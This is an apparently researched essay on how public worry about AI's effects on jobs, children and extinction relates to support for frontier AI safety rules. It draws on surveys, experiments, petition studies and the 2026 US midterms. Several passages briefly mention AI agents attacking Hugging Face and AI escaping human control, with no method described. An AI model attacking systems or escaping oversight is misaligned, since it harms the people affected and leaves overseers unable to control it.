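The advice to talk about jobs and children also draws on Seismic's June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. AI ranked low in importance among public problems, below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. But 57% of respondents were concerned about AI's effect on jobs, and 60% were concerned that it would replace human relationships. According to Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), people who wanted more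 AI regulation outnumbered those satisfied with current rules by three to one.

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners can raise AI's salience by tying it to problems people already consider important. That is plausible, but a politician could use retraining and benefits to satisfy voters worried about unemployment, without regulating AI models.

Extinction messages came last even though many people worry about losing control of AI. The paper cites surveys, including Seismic's, in which around 60% of people were concerned about this, about as many as were concerned about jobs. People may worry about losing control when a pollster brings it up but find extinction too remote or unlikely to act on.

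Many also thought AI could help against one of the dangers that frontier tests would look for. Respondents expected AI to do the most good in biosecurity and pandemic prevention, according to *Survey reveals chasm between public and expert views of AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. A commenter there pointed out that the phrase covers both engineered viruses and the next COVID-19, and the second is probably more familiar.

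Women and people with lower incomes were substantially more concerned than others about AI's negative effects. Seismic's press release puts women's concern at 2.2 times men's but omits the percentages behind the ratio. Concern about jobs was also stronger in the poorer groups, which makes sense because people with low incomes have less to live on after losing a job.

The pattern for women was different in a follow-up survey of 2,013 people in Sweden in March 2026. Futurion's *AI väntas förvärra nästan allt* ("AI is expected to worsen almost everything", 2026) reports the share of people who expected AI to improve each problem within five years, minus the share who expected AI to make it worse. This balance was lower among women than among men on disinformation (−36 points versus −25) and climate (−10 versus +8), but it was about −30 for both on unemployment.

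Swedish women were more pessimistic than men about AI in general but not about unemployment, which suggests that worry about jobs is partly separate from general pessimism, at least in Sweden. A message about jobs could therefore reach men who don't share women's other concerns about AI.

### People who fear for their jobs and people who fear for the world

To find likely activists, Seismic asked respondents to place themselves between 15 pairs of opposing statements about AI and the world. It combined answers that tended to go together into fewer scores, then used a statistical model to group people with similar scores into segments.

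The model gives each person a probability of belonging to each segment and assigns them to the most likely one. The borders between segments are blurry, since someone with a 40% chance of belonging to one and a 35% chance of belonging to another counts entirely as a member of the first. Seismic chose 20 segments using the Bayesian Information Criterion, BIC = −2 log *L* + *k* log *n*, where *L* measures how well the model fits the answers, *k* is the number of quantities it estimates, and *n* is the number of respondents. A lower BIC is better, so an extra segment has to improve the fit enough to justify the added complexity.

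Of the 20 groups, Seismic picked five whose members were unusually concerned about AI or saw their jobs as exposed to it, and were also more likely than average to take civic action. The paper focuses on two of them.

| | Tech-Positive Urbanites | World Guardians |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated size | 20.2 million | 31.2 million |
| Background | Highly educated, mostly in mid-level white-collar jobs, avid users of AI | More affluent, slightly older, socially progressive |
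| Own jobs | Twice as likely as average to say AI could soon do almost everything they do | Feel less vulnerable to AI |
| Wider dangers | Bias, misinformation, and effects on children and relationships | AI decisions in warfare (57%) and politics (54%); a harder life for future generations |
| Readiness to act | Join protests and other civic action much more often than average | High turnout at elections; sign petitions |

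The five countries have roughly 470 million adults, so these segments would be about 4% and 7% of the adult population. They are the closest this research comes to comparing people who fear for their own jobs with people who fear for the world.

Sixty percent of the World Guardians said there wasn't enough regulation of AI, the highest share of any segment, even though they felt their own jobs were relatively safe. They may still worry about other people's jobs, since they brought up job loss when Seismic interviewed them. They are also affluent, progressive and keen followers of the news, any of which could explain their view of regulation. "Regulation" here could equally mean rules on deepfakes or tests of frontier models.

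The Tech-Positive Urbanites talked about loss of control, but they feared that the wealthy would control the economy, whereas AI safety researchers worry about people losing control of AI. A focus-group participant from Florida said capitalism needs cheap labor to exploit, and another from Illinois complained about rich people and "tech bros" who see only dollar signs. Testing AI models for bioweapons knowledge wouldn't stop the wealthy from controlling the economy. The group also trusted AI more than most people did, at least for some tasks. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group, frequent AI users supported regulation but were more open to involving technology companies in it.

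These segments can't show that concern about AI makes people act, because Seismic selected them for both concern and action. Tech-Positive Urbanites who protest about AI may protest about many things.

The other three segments are the Anxious Alarmists, Diverse Dreamers and Stressed Strivers. *On the Razor's Edge*, a ChatGPT-written summary of Seismic's report from Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, describes the Alarmists as people who see AI as one more sign of decline, the Dreamers as hopeful but concerned for children's safety, and the Strivers as vulnerable to job loss. It also calls the Alarmists "disengaged", but Seismic chose all five segments partly for their civic engagement, so the summary's descriptions need checking against the full report.

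The same summary lists government licensing of advanced AI models among the measures that respondents strongly supported. If that is right, Seismic asked the same people about their jobs and about a frontier safety rule, so it could publish the cross-tabulation that the American pollsters haven't. It could start by comparing support for licensing among the Urbanites and the Guardians.

### How anger about jobs might lead to safety tests

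Trippenbach and colleagues want a campaign about everyday harms to also reduce catastrophic risk. In their account, pressure on politicians from people worried about different harms creates "policy demand", and lawmakers then pass measures that go beyond the harm that first caused the outrage. They compare this to the way air quality, biodiversity and energy security came together as "the environment", but offer the comparison as a guide to thinking, not a prediction.

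Its worked example is suicide after conversations with chatbots. Outrage over a child's death could lead to mandatory safety testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. A regulator with the staff and legal powers to hold back a chatbot that encourages self-harm could later use them on a model that helps people make pathogens. This is a good argument for such laws, whatever prompted them.

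But the example is about children, and the argument is much weaker for jobs. A chatbot that encourages suicide has a defect that a test could catch, whereas a model that replaces workers is doing what its maker intended.

The paper's evidence from Google searches also concerns children more than jobs. Worldwide searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when they rose along with searches for "AI suicide" after news of a 16-year-old's death. Major AI safety events had no comparable effect. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that search data are volatile and a poor guide to lasting mobilization. Searches can also come from journalists, students and lobbyists.

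Even when one bill covers both jobs and frontier safety, its sponsors can split it, as Obernolte and Trahan did with their draft. A campaign that had mobilized people over layoffs could then win a rule on disclosing layoffs and stop there, without pushing for the safety rules.

The paper warns that campaigns may not get beyond shallow measures, such as age limits for chatbots, unless campaigners deliberately present each harm as a reason for broader rules. It also warns that campaigns could provoke opposition from companies, which might dismiss the whole issue as a moral panic.

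Even so, it calls mobilization around everyday harms "necessary" for laws that reduce catastrophic risk. The burst of bills in Congress in the summer of 2026 is evidence against that, because it followed an attack by AI agents on Hugging Face, and the attack had nothing to do with jobs or children. Most of those bills haven't become law, so public pressure over everyday harms may still be necessary to pass them.

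### Articles about catastrophe and support for a pause

Trippenbach and colleagues have doubts about extinction messages for three psychological reasons. People avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay less attention to dangers unconnected to their own lives. Their evidence comes from other subjects, such as advertising and conversations with cancer patients, and they acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence about AI.

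Roniger's experiment for a University of Oxford master's dissertation suggests that messages about AI catastrophe can work. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles. All three explained that future AI could cause a catastrophe, through misuse or by escaping control. The "fear" article covered only the risks, the "hope" article highlighted promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

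| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Perceived risk of an existential catastrophe | Rose most after the fear article, then the mixed one, then the hope one |
| Support for a federal agency that regulates AI as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drugs | Higher than in the control group after all three articles, with no significant difference among them |
| Support for a six-month pause on certain AI development | The fear article had the strongest effect |
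| Intention to look for information or talk about AI's risks | Slightly higher after the fear or hope article |

The fear article raised the share of readers who gave existential risk the highest rating, 7 out of 7, from 2% to 9%, and cut the share who gave it the lowest rating to a third of the control group's level. These results count against the idea that thoughts of death make most people dismiss the danger, since the article would then have had little effect or backfired. Readers found the fear article less credible than the others, which partly offset its effect.

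These policies are also much closer to frontier safety rules than anything in the Seismic test. They include a pause on AI development, though only for six months, and an agency modeled on the FDA. Such an agency could amount to licensing, although some respondents may have pictured only a general watchdog.

Fear was the clearest predictor of support for the pause. People who felt more fear supported it more, and people who felt more hope supported it less. For the agency, believing that regulation would be effective seemed to be an even stronger predictor than fear. Roniger randomly assigned only the articles, not the feelings or beliefs, so these links may not be causal.

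The result for the agency may help explain why the job-worried participants in Seismic's focus groups rarely thought of politics. If people support a rule partly because they expect it to work, a campaigner would have to describe layoffs and also explain what the rule could do about them, which is hard for testing or licensing.

Worry about AI doesn't lead to support for regulation equally in every group. Roniger notes that Republicans saw AI as riskier but were less supportive of regulating it. She also calls the work "highly imperfect" because it tested many outcomes without firm hypotheses. She wrote only one article for each of the three appeals, so some of the differences may come from the writing rather than the emotion. Participants answered right after reading, and some of the effect may have faded within days.

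The findings from the Seismic test and Roniger's experiment can both be true, because people may prefer a message about jobs and still become more supportive of a pause after reading about extinction. Roniger had no article about jobs and Seismic didn't measure support for rules, so the two studies together can't show which message would gain more support for a frontier safety rule. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that Social Change Lab's randomized trial of 3,467 British adults in March 2026 compared willingness to act on different AI harms. A campaigner would also want to know which rules people favored after reading about each harm.

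Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about existential risks didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate ones, so a campaign about extinction doesn't seem to make people less worried about jobs.

### Other tests of extinction messages

Other studies that found extinction messages persuasive are weaker. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Soares co-wrote. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Trippenbach and colleagues had used the book's title as an example of a message that most people would probably dismiss. But the audience had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, which most people would not do, and Soares was promoting the argument.

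In a pilot study by Wilson, 56% of people who read a three-minute explanation of superintelligence said they had become moderately or much more supportive of federal AI regulation. People are poor judges of how much an article has changed their minds, and may report a change because the question suggests one is expected.

The best message may also depend on the rule. In the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, 64% of respondents wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. Their two top-rated reasons not to develop it were "replacement" and "extinction". The institute campaigns for such restrictions, but the result makes sense. Extinction is an obvious reason to stop companies from building superhuman AI, while a person worried about layoffs may care more about the AI that employers already use.

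Campaigners can combine several dangers in one message. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played messages to separate groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned dials to show their reactions. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one narrative supporting safety guardrails worked with every group. The narrative began with present problems, including jobs, data centers and harm to children, then moved on to the Hugging Face attack and ended with future catastrophes.

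This narrative is close to what Trippenbach and colleagues recommend, because it links everyday harms to broader rules. Engagious could also cite the attack as a real example of AI escaping control. No such example existed when Seismic ran its test in 2025. But focus groups are small, "guardrails" could mean almost any rule, and jobs were only one of five present-day problems in the narrative, so it might have worked just as well without mentioning them.

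## From opinion to action on petitions and at the ballot box

People who find a message about layoffs compelling and tell a pollster that the government should act may still do nothing themselves. Battiston and colleagues measured whether people would act by giving them real petitions to sign. Between October 10 and November 4, 2024, they surveyed 11,418 adults from online panels in the United States, Germany and Italy, with roughly equal numbers in each country. They published the results in March 2026 as a discussion paper, before peer review.

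In a control group of 3,304 people who read no political message, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI, and 45% were willing to sign a petition on Change.org. That 45% includes people who wanted more AI, because respondents could choose among three petitions.

| Petition | What it asked politicians to do | Willing to sign (control group) |
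|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | Protect workers from automation and AI | 17% |
| Balanced | Promote the technology and also protect workers from it | 16% |
| Optimistic | Promote automation and AI | 12% |

Since 66% expected fewer jobs and only 17% would sign the pessimistic petition, at least 74% of the people who expected job losses were unwilling to sign it. At least half of them would sign neither that petition nor the balanced one. None of the petitions mentioned testing, licensing or a pause, so willingness to sign one did not indicate support for frontier safety rules.

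### Intending to sign and signing

Almost 43% of the whole sample said they would sign a petition. Only 320 people did so, which is just under 3% of the sample and about one in 15 of those who had said they would.

Some of the drop comes from the survey's design. Respondents chose a petition partway through but got the link only on the last screen, because the polling company wouldn't allow it earlier. The survey was anonymous, whereas a signature is public. The researchers added about 30 fake signatures to each petition so that people wouldn't worry about being identifiable, but some may still have been unwilling to sign.

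A campaign shouldn't expect even 3% of the public to sign, though. These respondents were paid and had already spent about a quarter of an hour on the subject. Battiston and colleagues calculate that the same rate would produce 6.8 million signatures in the United States, but a campaign would first have to show the petition to every American.

Of the people who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. By a rough estimate, 9% of those who had picked the balanced petition went on to sign it, compared with 6% for the pessimistic one and 3% for the optimistic one. People who only wanted workers protected were therefore not the most likely to sign. About 115 of them did, or 1% of everyone surveyed.

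Of the signers, 88% endorsed protecting workers, but 64% endorsed promoting AI. Those 64% could support safety tests without contradicting themselves. They would be harder to persuade to sign a petition for a pause, since a pause would hold back a technology they had just asked politicians to promote.

### Three statements from an imaginary politician

The researchers randomly assigned everyone outside the control group to read one of three short statements, each from a fictitious politician. The optimistic politician said AI would raise productivity and create jobs, and promised to promote it. The pessimistic one said jobs would become scarcer and worse while "tech tycoons" took the benefits, and promised to protect workers. The balanced one called the future uncertain, described both possibilities, and promised both to promote AI and to protect workers. Participants had to answer questions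 about the statement correctly before they could continue.

The table shows each statement's effect in percentage points, compared with the control group. An asterisk marks effects that are not statistically significant at the 5% level.

| | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mentions job losses when giving reasons | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
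| Willing to sign any petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | +0.8* |
| Willing to sign the pessimistic petition | −2.3 | −1.4* | +0.9* |

The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 6.3 points in the United States and as much as 10.8 in Italy, but the smallest effect, 2.7 points in Germany, was not statistically significant. "Intervention" could mean policies as different as taxing robots and subsidizing their production.

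The 12.1-point rise in mentions of job losses is harder to interpret. Respondents had just passed a quiz in which one correct answer was that AI reduces employment opportunities, so some were probably repeating what they had read. None of the statements significantly changed how likely people thought they were to lose their own jobs, so any worry that the pessimistic statement raised must have been mostly about the country, unlike in experiments that showed workers a threat to their own jobs.

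The effect on policy views also seems to have faded. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the same people again in December and January, demand for intervention did not differ significantly between those who had read different statements. A sample that small could have missed an effect half the original size, but a campaign that wants lasting support probably can't rely on a single message.

Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicizing AI reduces people's readiness to act, but that conclusion fits only the optimistic and balanced statements, which each cut willingness to sign by about 3 points. The true effect of the pessimistic statement could plausibly lie anywhere between a drop of 1.7 points and a rise of 3.3.

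The drop may be partly due to the task rather than the statements' claims. The control group read nothing and took no quiz, so the other groups may have been less willing to sign because they were tired or annoyed. Comparing the optimistic and pessimistic groups is fairer because both read a statement and took a similar quiz. People who read the pessimistic statement, which warned of job losses, were 3.8 points more willing to sign than people who read the reassuring one, a difference that chance would rarely produce. A fourth group that read and answered questions about something unrelated would have shown how much the task itself put people off.

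The pessimistic statement mobilized respondents over 65 the most, though they were not the people with the most to lose. It raised their willingness to sign the pessimistic petition by 7.7 points. Among blue-collar workers, willingness appeared to fall by about 5 points, though that could be chance. The researchers compared many groups, but the effect on older people is unlikely to be chance because it is about four times its standard error. In the Seismic test, older Americans with adult children were also among the most receptive to messages about jobs.

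None of this shows whether warnings about jobs lead more people to actually sign a petition. The researchers couldn't match signatures on Change.org to the statements people had read. Even if they had, with about 3% signing, they would probably have missed an increase of less than about 1.2 percentage points, which is equivalent to about 40% more signatures.

### The policies that gained support

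Respondents could also select any number of nine policies. The researchers grouped four as redistribution (a minimum wage, a universal income, lower taxes on labor and higher unemployment benefits) and two as constraints on big tech (breaking up the largest technology companies and stronger regulation of AI and social media). The table leaves out the few respondents who admitted they had not paid full attention.

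| Effect in percentage points | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on firms that use robots | −1.6* | +0.5* | +2.4 |
| Constraints on big tech | +2.4 | +4.8 | +2.5 |
| Redistribution | +2.7 | +2.9 | +2.7 |
| Education and training | +5.7 | +5.1 | +3.3 |
| Tax credits for innovation | +3.8 | +3.9 | +0.4* |

The pessimistic and optimistic statements raised support for constraints on big tech by the same amount, so a warning about jobs can't be the reason. Perhaps reading any politician's promise to do something about AI made people select more policies. Job worry better explains the increase in support for a tax on robots, which occurred only after the pessimistic statement. That tax is also the policy that most directly discourages employers from replacing workers.

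None of the nine policies concerned frontier models. The one that mentioned regulating AI described it as protecting privacy, limiting data collection and facial recognition, and restricting the spread of information without consent. Some respondents mentioned catastrophe when they gave their own reasons for intervention. The researchers' coding instructions include the example answer that AI "could destroy Earth and human civilization". But the researchers grouped such answers with worries about surveillance and misinformation, so the results don't show how many people wanted protection from a disaster.

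### Why parties avoided AI, and why some stopped

Battiston and colleagues also asked why party leaders in the three countries had hardly mentioned AI in their Facebook posts or election programs. They suggest that populists saw nothing to gain because the public held moderate views on the issue. Mainstream parties couldn't benefit either, because messages about AI did little to build support for the redistribution and regulation they usually offer. It was also unclear who would win or lose from the technology. They think the parties were probably right to wait.

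Their evidence for a moderate public includes a polarization index, which is four times the optimistic share of people times the pessimistic share. It is 1 if half the people are on each side and 0 if one side is empty. The index was 0.33 for respondents' initial opinions about AI and jobs and about 0.17 for the petitions they signed.

A low score can mean that people hold moderate views or that one side has few supporters. Three times as many people signed the pessimistic petition as the optimistic one. A politician might welcome such an issue because taking the popular side offends few voters.

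That is roughly what happened with data centers in 2026. Pew Research Center found in *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) that 61% of registered voters disliked political leaders who supported building data centers near them, while 8% liked such leaders. By the same formula, those shares give an index of only 0.20. Yet Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa, who won the Texas governorship, made data centers a central part of their campaigns, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that Hinojosa's opponent, Governor Greg Abbott, had wanted Texas to be the "epicenter of AI development" but then promised to stop issuing permits for data centers.

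So low polarization didn't keep politicians away, and uncertainty about who will win and lose explains more of the pattern. A data center has a known location, so its neighbors can work out how it might affect their water and electricity bills, and a candidate can promise to block it. But no one can yet say which workers AI will replace or which districts they vote in.

In March, a Eurasia Group analyst expected AI to reach voters through both data centers and worker protection, as "background music" to the campaign, according to GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* (2026). CBS News' account names candidates who ran on data centers but none who ran on protecting jobs from AI. Neither party had won the public's confidence on AI as a whole. About four in ten adults trusted neither party to handle it in a late-September AP-NORC poll, the Los Angeles Times reported.

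### How much AI mattered to voters in the midterms

Surveys around the election of November 3, 2026, give very different impressions of AI's importance.

| Survey | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September | More likely to vote for a candidate who supports stricter guardrails for AI development | Nearly 75% |
| Pew Research Center, published in October | AI is very important to their vote | 44% |
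| NBC News exit poll | Data centers were a "crucial" or "major" factor in their vote for Congress | 56% |
| Cygnal, after the election | AI was what drove their vote | 1% |

Most of the difference comes from the form of the questions. The Quinnipiac poll, reported in WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026), measured which candidate people would prefer if the two differed on AI, but real candidates differ on many things. Pew let voters call any number of issues very important, and AI came eleventh of 16, far behind the economy at 84%. Democratic voters were more likely than Republican voters to consider AI very important (54% to 34%).

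The exit poll also let voters name many factors. Its 56% is well below the roughly nine in ten voters who called government corruption a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living (CBS News, 2026). Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, appears to have asked for the main thing that drove people's votes, and AI came last, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026), which quotes Cygnal's founder. These findings are compatible because a majority of voters may have cared about data centers while almost no one cared most about AI.

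Cygnal's respondents still put AI companies and data centers, along with health insurers and drug makers, among the industries Democrats should crack down on. Voters can want the winners to act on an issue that didn't decide their vote. That gives a new Congress some encouragement to regulate AI, but legislators have less reason to fear losing their seats if they don't.

### Jobs, data centers or safety

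None of these results shows whether voters who cited AI meant jobs, data centers or safety. Even the subject of the exit poll question is unclear, since Nazzaro and Frazin say it was about data centers, while Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* says it was about AI and data centers. Under either wording, a voter who called the issue a crucial factor might have feared layoffs, a higher electricity bill or an AI system beyond human control.

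The closest evidence on reasons comes from a survey of 1,000 adults in August, in which 65% opposed data centers in their communities. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, an analysis by the researchers who ran the survey, lists the reasons that people gave in their own words:

- 28% mentioned harm to the environment.
- 15% mentioned their quality of life, such as noise.
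- 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry.
- 10% mentioned the cost of utilities.

Job loss is not on this list, though some people who distrusted AI may have been thinking of it. One of them wanted AI "proven safe" before large-scale deployment, which is close to a demand for testing. But the researchers asked why people opposed data centers, and those reasons may not affect how they vote.

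Campaigners and analysts have offered their own interpretations of the vote. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centers represent both rising energy prices and voters' fear of losing their jobs to AI. Lundry (2026) argues in *Data Center Doldrums* that the election was about affordability and that data centers were the part of that issue voters could see. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, said in Newsweek's webinar that voters weren't angry about any one thing AI was doing, but felt the world was slipping out of their control. Mamo had heard from voters directly, but none of the three measured why people voted as they did.

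The local ballot measures are the best evidence that people acted on their opinions. By Lundry's count, the side that wanted to restrict data centers won 46 of 47 measures in 10 states, with 73% of about 260,000 votes. In Wilmington, Ohio, residents gathered enough signatures to force votes on four rezonings for data centers. About 80% voted to overturn them, even though the developer's deal had reportedly already collapsed. Petitions can evidently work when they lead to a binding decision about a particular piece of land, but the Change.org petitions asked only for unspecified policies.

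These votes are still weak evidence of support for frontier AI rules. Blocking a data center in one town doesn't require anyone to test a model, and the developer may build elsewhere. The measures were also on ballots people were already casting, so supporting one took almost no extra effort.

It is also uncertain whether opposition to data centers changed many votes for Congress. In the August survey, opponents of data centers favored Democratic House candidates over Republicans by 48% to 25%, and a link remained after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. But people who already planned to vote Democratic may have adopted the party's view of data centers. President Trump's approval rating was 38% in the early exit polls, so Democratic candidates had other advantages. Most Republicans also opposed a data center in their area, according to CBS News, but Republicans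 still voted overwhelmingly for their party's candidates. The local measures let them vote against data centers without voting against their party.
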